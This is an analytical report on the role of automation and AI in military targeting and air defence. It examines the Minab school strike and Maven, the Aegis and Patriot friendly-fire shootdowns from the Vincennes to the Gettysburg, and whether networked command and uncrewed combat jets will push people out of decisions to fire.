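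Other accounts give Maven a larger role. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, the school was added to an AI-generated list "without adequate human supervision." O'Connor writes that by November, press reports citing American officials also blamed over-reliance on AI.

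Maven could have contributed only by proposing the school as a target or by presenting the old entry in a way that made reviewers trust it more. Just Security raises the second possibility, noting that a building an analyst marked as military years ago looks more convincing as a ranked target with exact coordinates on a modern map, even though the evidence has not improved. Neither possibility has been established. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

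CNN's report complicates the case against the software. If officers overruled the planning platform's warnings that the intelligence was old, that is almost the opposite of automation bias. Public reports do not make clear whether the warnings appeared in Maven or another system. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The system's logs could show who first nominated the school and what the reviewers saw on their screens, but the Pentagon has not released them.

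A third explanation is that the Pentagon had cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian deaths. Crootof writes that after adopting a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, the Pentagon hired about 166 people for the work. Congress also required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth greatly reduced after taking office in January 2025. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the center, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. TribLive also reported cuts at CENTCOM. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had systematically failed to carry out its civilian-harm plan, according to ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026).

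The cuts caused the strike only if the missing staff would have reviewed this school in time and the target developers would have used their work. This is plausible but hard to show. The record stayed wrong through 2023 and 2024, when the center was open, and Bryant said people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. The cuts therefore cannot explain the original error, though they may explain why fewer people were looking for errors when the United States began preparing to strike thousands of targets.

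The last explanation is haste, which requires that commanders knew the data was old, had time to check it and chose not to. CNN's sources support the claims that commanders knew and that they chose not to check. The commanders probably had time, because the senators say the administration spent weeks planning the war, and the school could not move. If CNN's sources are right, haste is the strongest explanation of why the strike went ahead, because commanders bypassed the warnings after all the earlier mistakes, when they could still have corrected them. But the sources are anonymous, and the inquiry that could confirm their account is unpublished. The Intercept (2026) reported that Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" on 2 March. The remark suggests impatience with restrictions, but he made it after the strike, so it is weak evidence of how officers chose this target.

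These explanations are compatible, since an old entry can pass through fast software to a reduced staff whose commanders are pressing them to hurry. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that already in 2017, long before the recent cuts, he could barely find people to fill posts. Human Rights Watch's *School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) concludes that the military clearly did not take all the feasible precautions it was obliged to take, a conclusion that does not depend on which explanations are right.

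### Which check would have stopped each strike

| | Belgrade, 1999 | Kunduz, 2015 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | An officer estimated the target's position from nearby addresses | The crew matched a spoken description to the wrong building | Staff left an old military entry unchanged |
| Who knew better | Officials who had visited the embassy | Headquarters staff with the no-strike list | The analyst who wrote the 2019 note |
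| Protected-site check | Databases had the embassy's old address | The list was correct, but the crew did not have it | Target developers did not know about the school |
| Last warning | An officer doubted the location | The crew radioed the hospital's coordinates | Alerts reportedly said the intelligence was old |
| Check that would have stopped it | Searching a list with the embassy's new address | Comparing the radioed coordinates with the list | Comparing the entry with current pictures or maps |

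The Belgrade strike required two independent errors. An officer mislocated the directorate, and the search did not expose the bad estimate because the databases still had the embassy's old address. In Minab, one wrong entry may have been enough, because the recorded target was itself the building that needed protection. Reviewers could approve an attack on a school after correctly confirming that the coordinates matched the record.

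In Kunduz, the no-strike list was adequate but the check against it was too slow. A program at headquarters could have compared the crew's coordinates with the list in well under a second and sounded an alarm. Automation suits this task, which involves little more than measuring the distance between two points. The same program would have raised no alarm in Belgrade, where the list was wrong, and it would have helped in Minab only if somebody had put the school on the list.

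The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. The added work could be modest. If the software flagged 50 of the 1,000 targets planned for an opening day, and an analyst spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 25 hours, or just over eight hours for three analysts. Public maps can be wrong, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school to protect it, so a conflict should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal from the target list.

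A warning is useful only if someone has to act on it. In Belgrade and, if CNN's sources are right, in Minab, a warning existed before the attack, but the target stayed on the list. Commanders could instead suspend a target until a named officer has resolved the warning and recorded the reasons. The delay might mean losing a missile launcher that is about to drive away, but a building that has stood in the same place for decades will still be there the next day.

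## Automated air defence and the people who supervise it

An air defence crew usually can't wait for someone to check a target's record, as the planners of an attack on a building can, because a ballistic missile may arrive within a minute or two of appearing on the radar. For more than forty years, air defence crews have therefore had weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot. The two with the longest public record are the American systems Aegis, which protects warships, and Patriot, which the US Army and several allies use on land.

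### How Aegis and Patriot work

Both systems begin much as SAGE did, with a computer turning radar echoes into tracks. The computer or an operator then classifies each track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The main clues are how the object flies and whether it responds to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. An aircraft that doesn't respond isn't necessarily hostile, since its transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code.

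Next, the computer ranks the threats, largely by how soon they will arrive and what they will hit. Patriot can predict where a missile will land, according to MIT Technology Review, so a crew doesn't have to waste an interceptor on one heading for empty desert. Finally, the computer works out when an interceptor must launch.

Patriot has two firing modes, described in *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight.

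Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where hardly anything friendly flies. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft are common. Hawley objects that the automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

Aegis crews have finer control. They can write rules in advance about which speeds, heights and directions make a track suspicious, and decide whether the computer should only label such a track or also fire at it. A crew can also require that a person make every launch decision, as the crew of USS *Vincennes* did in 1988.

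### Why missile defence leaves seconds

Suppose a Patriot radar picks up a ballistic missile 100 kilometres away, approaching at 1,500 metres a second, and the crew wants to hit it at least 20 kilometres out. The missile will cover those 80 kilometres in 53 seconds. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second needs 20 seconds to reach it. If the computer takes another ten to classify the track, the crew has 23 seconds to decide whether to fire. If six missiles arrive together, a single operator has less than four seconds for each.

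An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would take 320 seconds to cover the same 80 kilometres. After the same deductions, the crew would have almost five minutes, enough to query the aircraft again, call headquarters or wait to see whether it turns. Mistaking an aircraft for a missile is therefore especially dangerous, because the crew then believe they have no time to check.

### Iran Air Flight 655

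On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. People often describe the crew as having trusted a faulty computer. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that senior Navy officers feared at the time that Aegis was to blame. The Pentagon first said that the aircraft had been diving outside the normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

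Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry checked these claims against the ship's data tapes and reported the results in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

| | The ship's report later that day | What Aegis recorded at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
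| IFF reply | A code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only the airliner's assigned code |

The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The IFF equipment did not follow aircraft automatically, and a sailor checking the airliner's identity left it aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground probably sent the reply that the sailor attributed to the airliner, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship. The sailor announced a possible F-14. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this.

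In the last minute, another sailor repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser passed on the reports without checking the display directly in front of him, and later said he'd had no reason to doubt the men. Navy medical staff suggested that the sailor, convinced that he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously made the evidence fit an attack.

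The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner. He had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had less than a minute to decide once the airliner came within ten miles. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and loose equipment around the control room.

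Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. The crew made too little use of correct data, which is nearly the reverse of the common account. But the design did not help them, because the large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at each console.

A reused track number may also have misled the captain. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that the captain asked about track 4474, the airliner's original number. By then the computer had given the airliner a new number, 4131, and assigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet. The crew answered that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

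Fogarty's timeline supports part of this. Two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator briefly called up the number 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Fogarty ruled out a second aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone could still have asked about the old number, 4474. If the Navy's history is right, the sensor data were still correct, but reusing the number was a serious design fault.

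Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, then head of CENTCOM, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because a climbing aircraft could also have attacked. Crowe also argued that the crew would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label. But the captain of USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft and judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the airliner was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats.

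The clearest case of misplaced trust in the computer happened on the *Sides*. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that its captain thought the aircraft was an airliner but did not tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed Aegis gave the cruiser a better picture than he had.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, find a way to make the IFF equipment follow a selected track, and train crews to tell attackers from airliners. The defence secretary approved the inquiry's findings and withdrew a letter of censure that Crist had given the air defence adviser.

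### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. An Air Force AWACS, a large radar aircraft, was controlling the airspace, and people made nearly every decision in the incident.

The fighter pilots found two slow, low-flying aircraft on their radars and checked them with IFF. The helicopters were inside the zone but using the code for flights outside it. The pilots also tried an encrypted IFF mode but got no steady reply, and investigators never fully explained why. Controllers on the AWACS had tracked the helicopters earlier and marked them as friendly, but none warned the pilots.

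The lead pilot then flew past to look. He mistook the Black Hawks, which had large external fuel tanks, for Iraqi Hind gunships. His wingman radioed that he could see two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds. About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the firing of the missiles. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than half that time after learning of a possible threat.

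Commanders later tightened the rules for attacking helicopters and put the Army's flights on the same schedules and radio procedures as the fighters. The case shows that removing automation does not prevent such mistakes, and that visual identification can fail, though Fogarty had called it the only positive way to tell an airliner from an attacker.

### Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile flying straight at the battery. The Tornado did not respond to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

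A Royal Air Force inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), explained why the battery's computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The classification criteria were much broader than the Iraqi threat required because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. If the battery's crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed.

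Several safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's IFF probably had a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also blamed the Tornado's IFF and found that the battery's crew had followed the rules.

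The response to the first case contributed to the second. Commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby to allow another chance to check each target. On 2 April, Patriot registered a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare to fire, but the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

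According to official summaries, however, two batteries had misidentified White's aircraft as an incoming missile and soldiers had broken launch procedures (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). The military released these findings more than 20 months after White's death (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). If Hawley is right about the false track, a better IFF system might not have saved White, because no one was trying to identify his aircraft.

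Human oversight did not prevent either shootdown. By the British account, the people in the loop wrongly approved the shot at the Tornado. With a human on the loop, the system fired at the F/A-18 because an officer had forgotten, or never knew, which mode it was in.

The Royal Air Force recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The US Air Force stopped letting Patriot crews fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because permission could take longer to obtain than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. No more missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defence remained unknown.

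### The case for automatic fire

Patriot also stopped Iraqi ballistic missiles, which was the job the Army had sent it to do. Nine missiles threatened areas it was defending. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, Patriot units engaged all nine, destroyed eight and probably destroyed the ninth. None caused damage or deaths. Hawley, a critic of how the Army used the automatic mode, agrees that ballistic missile defence is too fast and complex for a person to control each step. A crew that distrusted the computer and checked everything might let a large salvo through.

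These nine interceptions are good evidence for automation, but they were not its hardest test. The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow, came in small numbers and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight.

Patriot's error rate in the same campaign depends heavily on whether errors are counted per engagement or per friendly sortie. American units carried out 11 engagements, and two of them (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot destroyed about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Friendly flights outnumbered the ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate per flight could produce a large share of wrong shots. The 18 percent is a better guide to how far a crew should trust an alarm, although 11 engagements are too few to give a precise rate.

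Automation can also fail by not firing. In 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. Congress's auditors blamed a software fault in the Patriot battery there, in a report reprinted by The Register (2004). The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second but could not store one tenth exactly in binary, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tick. After about 100 hours of running, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

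No operator could have corrected this by watching the screen more carefully. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error, but the crew had to know to do so. Supervision can stop a wrong launch when the crew have independent evidence, but it is much less useful against a missile that the system never shows them.

### Training and skill loss

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence center asked Hawley's laboratory how soldiers could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." According to the Defense Science Board's figures, about 60 Patriot units each spent 30 days in the campaign and together engaged only nine ballistic missiles, or one for every 200 days that a unit was deployed. Most crews therefore had no chance to learn from a real engagement.

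Hawley argues that automation often increases the skill operators need, although many people expect the opposite. Routine work disappears, but the operator still has to understand the software well enough to recognise the rare case it gets wrong. The operator also gets less practice and becomes slower to take over. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if a person is sitting at the console.

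After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut training and used less experienced crews, partly because it thought Patriot had done very well. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that operational tests had already shown the system confusing one kind of track with another, but crews were not trained to deal with this and practised fixed drills instead. After the two shootdowns, an Army board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

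Hawley had set out many of the same risks before the shootdowns, in an unpublished 1992 paper. According to Hawley, an officer who had helped investigate the shootdowns told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened." This is only one officer's opinion, and Hawley could not predict in the paper when accidents would happen or how many there would be.

Better training would not have fixed all of Patriot's problems. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly in 2003, as it had in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had repaired it. The Board also found that the links between radars and headquarters were so weak that "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone." Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army advised crews that year to run Patriot manually and to avoid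 "autonomous fire units." In air defence, this term usually means batteries operating without a headquarters, not weapons that choose their own targets.

The Army later increased oversight of each decision to fire and taught operators to question the computer's labels. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar errors still appeared in tests of new software, especially when testers departed from the script.

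### USS Gettysburg

Around midnight on 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. No one was seriously hurt. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both fighters for cruise missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles*. The carrier group had spent hours defending itself against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement, and many of its aircraft were returning to the carrier.

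The *Gettysburg*'s equipment gave its crew a worse picture than Aegis had given the *Vincennes*. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists problems with IFF, the cruiser's radar and the radar aircraft supporting it. Link 16, the data link that carries tracks between ships and aircraft, kept dropping out. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the cruiser had already shot down an aircraft. The title of Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) suggests how little time there was.

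The Navy did not accept the equipment failures as an excuse. Its investigators found the captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information available, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Fogarty had applied a similar test to Rogers, the captain of the *Vincennes*, and called his decision prudent. The difference was that Rogers's crew had given him false reports of a descending F-14.

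The investigation also criticised the people around the captain. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. On the *Vincennes*, an officer had suggested once that the aircraft might be an airliner, and received a raised hand in reply. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes some of the problems as systemic. Replacing the captain would not have fixed the unreliable data link, although a cautious captain might have held fire because of it.

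The obvious remedy is for cruisers and carrier aircraft to train together in exercises that simulate link failures and friendly aircraft returning during an attack. Fogarty had proposed similar exercises 36 years earlier, mixing airliners with attackers.

### Friendly fire in the war on Iran

The United States has lost four fighters to apparent friendly fire in the war on Iran, according to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026). An F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and its pilot ejected. CENTCOM's preliminary investigation blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The case looks more like the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown than the Patriot cases because an aircraft did the shooting, but software may still have contributed to the wrong identification.

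Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down an American jet earlier in the war. Its pilot ejected, then ejected again about a month later when a missile hit his aircraft over Iran, according to the sources in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026). Allies need compatible IFF codes and a shared picture of the airspace, and the Tornado case shows how either can fail even between close partners.

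It is too early to blame automation for these losses. Investigators would first need to establish what label each crew saw, whether the target answered IFF, and who or what gave the final command to fire.

### AI for identifying threats

In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for AI that can combine data from many sensors and identify space and missile threats quickly enough to guide operations. Existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current," according to the request, which is quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). The project, called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, addresses a weakness related to one in Patriot's software, whose overly broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles contributed to the Tornado's loss.

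If better identification software had cut Patriot's rate of mistakes in 2003 by nine-tenths, the expected number of friendly aircraft destroyed would have fallen from two to 0.2. Such software could use many more clues than fixed speed and height limits do. For example, it might have compared the supposed anti-radiation missile with the air tasking order and recognised it as a Tornado due back at that base.

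But faster analysis cannot supply missing information. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct data link to headquarters, and would have needed one to compare the track with anyone else's. Software trained mainly on past attacks may also misclassify a new missile or an unusual friendly manoeuvre, so testers would have to include cases that its developers had not seen.

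## Whether networked command leads to autonomous weapons

CJADC2 is meant to connect isolated units like the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. Such a network makes it easier to consult a person before attacking. Some people still expect it to push humans out of decisions to attack, because once computers carry every sighting, recommendation and order, waiting for a person's approval may seem to be the only delay left to remove.

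### What CJADC2 is meant to connect

The Pentagon began the effort in 2019 and extended it to allies in 2023. The original slogan was "every sensor-to-every shooter." If a Navy ship's radar spotted a cruise missile heading for an air base, for example, the track would go straight to whichever Army battery or fighter could best stop it. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) cites a senior Air Force official who said people now largely regard this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

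CJADC2 is a concept, not a system that the Pentagon can buy. In October 2024 the team coordinating it listed 12 functions that the services' systems should perform. They include tracking a target continuously, managing rules of engagement and sharing data with allies. Another is to "generate relevant courses of action and select optimal courses." The list does not specify whether a person or a program makes the selection.

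Each service has its own project. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System is meant to let commanders direct forces from many scattered sites instead of one large headquarters. The Army has Project Convergence and the Navy has Project Overmatch. Regional commands have also built networks, including one in the Pacific that shares targets among the services.

GAO found in April 2025 that these organisations were working largely in isolation. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 that year but had no agreed way to decide which projects deserved the money or to measure progress. Officials at several regional and specialised commands could not explain how their work fitted into CJADC2. In many operations centers, analysts still copied data by hand from one screen to another. An earlier GAO review had found that the Pentagon had not yet defined which existing systems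 would be included.

Some of the obstacles have little to do with AI. Overly strict secrecy rules stop data from moving between organisations, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on the problem. Suppliers often own the interfaces to their software, so the government cannot freely connect it to anything else. Officials also worried about becoming dependent on the one company whose AI software the Pentagon was using in its experiments.

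Older weapons are also hard to network. The Watch (2026), a military magazine, quotes Lockheed Martin vice president Ron Fehlen as saying that most American defence systems communicate in "about a dozen different software languages." If every pair of 12 languages needed its own translator, engineers would have to build and maintain 66. A common standard would reduce that to 12, but all the services would have to agree on it.

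Smaller connections between systems do work. In one of a series of Pentagon experiments, staff connected a planning system to a logistics system so that planners could see at once whether supplies would support a course of action. Central Command credited tools from another experiment with a tenfold rise in the number of targets it could act on in a day. This is probably the same increase that officials attribute to Maven. If so, connecting databases may have contributed as much as image recognition. Other examples are the planning tools that the Air Force linked in 2026 and the threat-warning tool that special operations forces used in the war on Iran.

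None of this forms a single network. GAO recommended setting a framework for investment, sharing lessons from experiments, and dealing with the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted two of these recommendations and partly accepted the other, but GAO still lists all three as open.

### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

The U.S. Air Force is also developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. They carry weapons and depend on data links, so they are a good test of whether connecting forces removes people from the decision to fire. The two designs so far are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. Rogoway (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026 and wants at least 500 of these first-generation aircraft by 2032.

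The pilot of the crewed fighter gives the drones orders rather than steering them. *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that in a trial early in 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an older drone to manoeuvre, change its route, fly patrols and carry out simulated attacks. Fighters flew in formation with the new aircraft that summer but did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave orders to a Fury for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes these orders as high-level directives, which the Fury's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

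Software determines how the aircraft turns, climbs and positions itself, while the pilot decides what the aircraft should try to do. If the pilot orders a patrol over a strait, the software calculates the turns. If the pilot then orders an attack on an approaching fighter, the software calculates the course and when the missile will have a good chance of hitting.

Firing the missile requires a further human decision. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who works on the aircraft at Air Combat Command, told a 2026 conference that software could identify threats and recommend attacks but that operators still had to confirm that a target was hostile and authorise the shot. He cited the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026) also quotes Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot who tests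 such software at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. His team makes its AI agents ask permission even before simulated shots.

The Fury fired its first missile in July 2026. It took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, its software received a target's track, and it fired after an operator ordered it to attack. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes an Anduril executive calling this a "beyond-line-of-sight strike," which suggests that the data links reached further than a direct radio signal could. The Vengeance followed in November, firing from an internal weapons bay, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026).

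Both missiles flew at targets that existed only in software. The tests showed that the aircraft could launch a missile on an operator's order, but not that anyone could reliably identify an enemy through the aircraft's sensors. Turkish and Australian uncrewed jets had already fired at real target drones in December 2025.

The Air Force has long described air combat as the main job of its first uncrewed jets. But Newdick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions*, reports that engineers have begun fitting ground-attack weapons to the Fury. Using the aircraft for ground attack would put civilians at much greater risk, because it might have to distinguish an army truck from a farmer's.

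### Fighters flown by AI

A related line of research puts AI in control of ordinary fighters. Tests of the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, showed that an AI agent could fly a dogfight, according to DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency. In May 2024 the aircraft pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour with Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, aboard (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Two years later, AI agents used an infrared sensor on the aircraft to make 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*).

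The Air Force is converting standard F-16s in a program called VENOM. The first flights, in June 2026, checked that the aircraft worked properly with the new equipment. About a month later, an AI agent took control in flight while a pilot monitored it from the cockpit (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI mock dogfights within visual range as routine and names combat beyond visual range as the next step. Others have already tried simpler forms of this. In May and June 2025, Sweden's Saab and Germany's Helsing flew Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, on a Gripen E fighter three times. The pilot handed control to Centaur, which manoeuvred against a distant opponent and told the pilot when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen. McMullen's team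 has flown an F-15E and an F-16 with two AI-controlled drones in a long-range two-against-two exercise.

These flights are strong evidence that software can fly a fighter well enough for combat manoeuvres, but much weaker evidence that it can decide whom to shoot. In a test, everyone knows in advance which aircraft is the enemy, and no airliner or returning Tornado flies into the area. Centaur also left firing to the pilot.

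### When approval is the slowest step

People who expect networks to lead to autonomous weapons, whether they welcome or fear it, rely on several premises. One is that as software speeds up everything else, waiting for a person will be too great a disadvantage.

An uncrewed jet and an enemy fighter, each with missiles that have a range of 50 kilometres, might approach each other at a combined 600 metres a second. If a pilot starts considering the shot at 50 kilometres and takes ten seconds, the aircraft will be 44 kilometres apart at launch. An enemy that fires without waiting for human approval can launch ten seconds earlier. But if sensors find the enemy at 100 kilometres, the pilot has 83 seconds to decide before either side can fire, so approval need not delay the shot. The premise that human approval takes too long is strongest for stealthy opponents that are detected late, and for dogfights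 in which a chance to shoot may last only a second or two.

Ground targets rarely impose such limits. Officers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps told GAO that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during one operation and that advanced AI might raise this to 5,000. At five minutes each, reviewing that many would take about 17 people working around the clock, which a headquarters could staff if it considered the reviews worth doing.

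### When jamming cuts the link

An enemy will try to jam the links between uncrewed aircraft and their operators, and links also fail on their own, as *Gettysburg*'s crew found. An aircraft that needs an operator's permission to fire cannot fire while its link is down.

An uncrewed jet that loses contact with its operator can return to base, keep flying without firing, attack a target that a person approved earlier, or select a target itself. Only the last makes it an autonomous weapon. A cruise missile needs no operator during its flight because someone approved the coordinates before launch, and the same method would work for an uncrewed jet attacking a runway.

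Moving targets are harder. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "last mile targeting", in which software takes over after a weapon loses contact with its operator, from weapons that are autonomous throughout an attack. If an operator selects a tank on video and the link fails 500 metres from it, software can follow the same tank, and a person has still chosen the target. But if the tank disappears behind a barn and two tanks come out, the software must either abort or choose between them.

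Jamming is a real reason to want autonomous weapons, because an aircraft that can fight alone is more useful when the network works poorly. But jamming supports the claim that networked command leads to autonomous weapons only if a force has come to depend on the speed of its network and wants to keep that speed when the network fails.

### One pilot and many aircraft

A fighter pilot trying to survive cannot also fly four other aircraft. Borger said that orders based on intent would let one operator manage several aircraft while concentrating on tactics. The two-against-two exercise at Eglin was mainly meant to measure the workload of a pilot leading such a team. The testers recommended improving how the cockpit showed what each drone was doing and would do next.

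This is good evidence that software must do most of the flying, but it does not show that software must also approve the shots, which are far fewer. The Fury has one weapon station under each wing. If each station holds one missile, four Furies carry eight, so their pilot has at most eight shots to approve before they land.

Requests that arrive close together could still overwhelm the pilot. Three might come within five seconds while a missile is chasing the pilot's own jet. A working network could route them to someone less busy, such as a controller on a radar aircraft 200 kilometres away. If no network were available, the Furies would have to hold fire or act alone.

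### Rivals that may not wait

Borger also told the conference that adversaries were producing more aircraft and weapons, and that this had eroded America's advantage in the air. The Air Force wants the uncrewed jets partly to restore its numbers. If an enemy's aircraft fired without approval and won more fights as a result, American commanders would face strong pressure to let their own aircraft do the same.

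Public evidence does not show whether networked command is leading China to autonomous weapons. China displayed several uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but the display did not show who would approve their shots. In 2018 China supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but attached criteria that *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls technologically and logically implausible. One was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Almost any real weapon could escape such a ban, so China's support for it gives rivals little reassurance, but it does not prove that China is building autonomous aircraft either.

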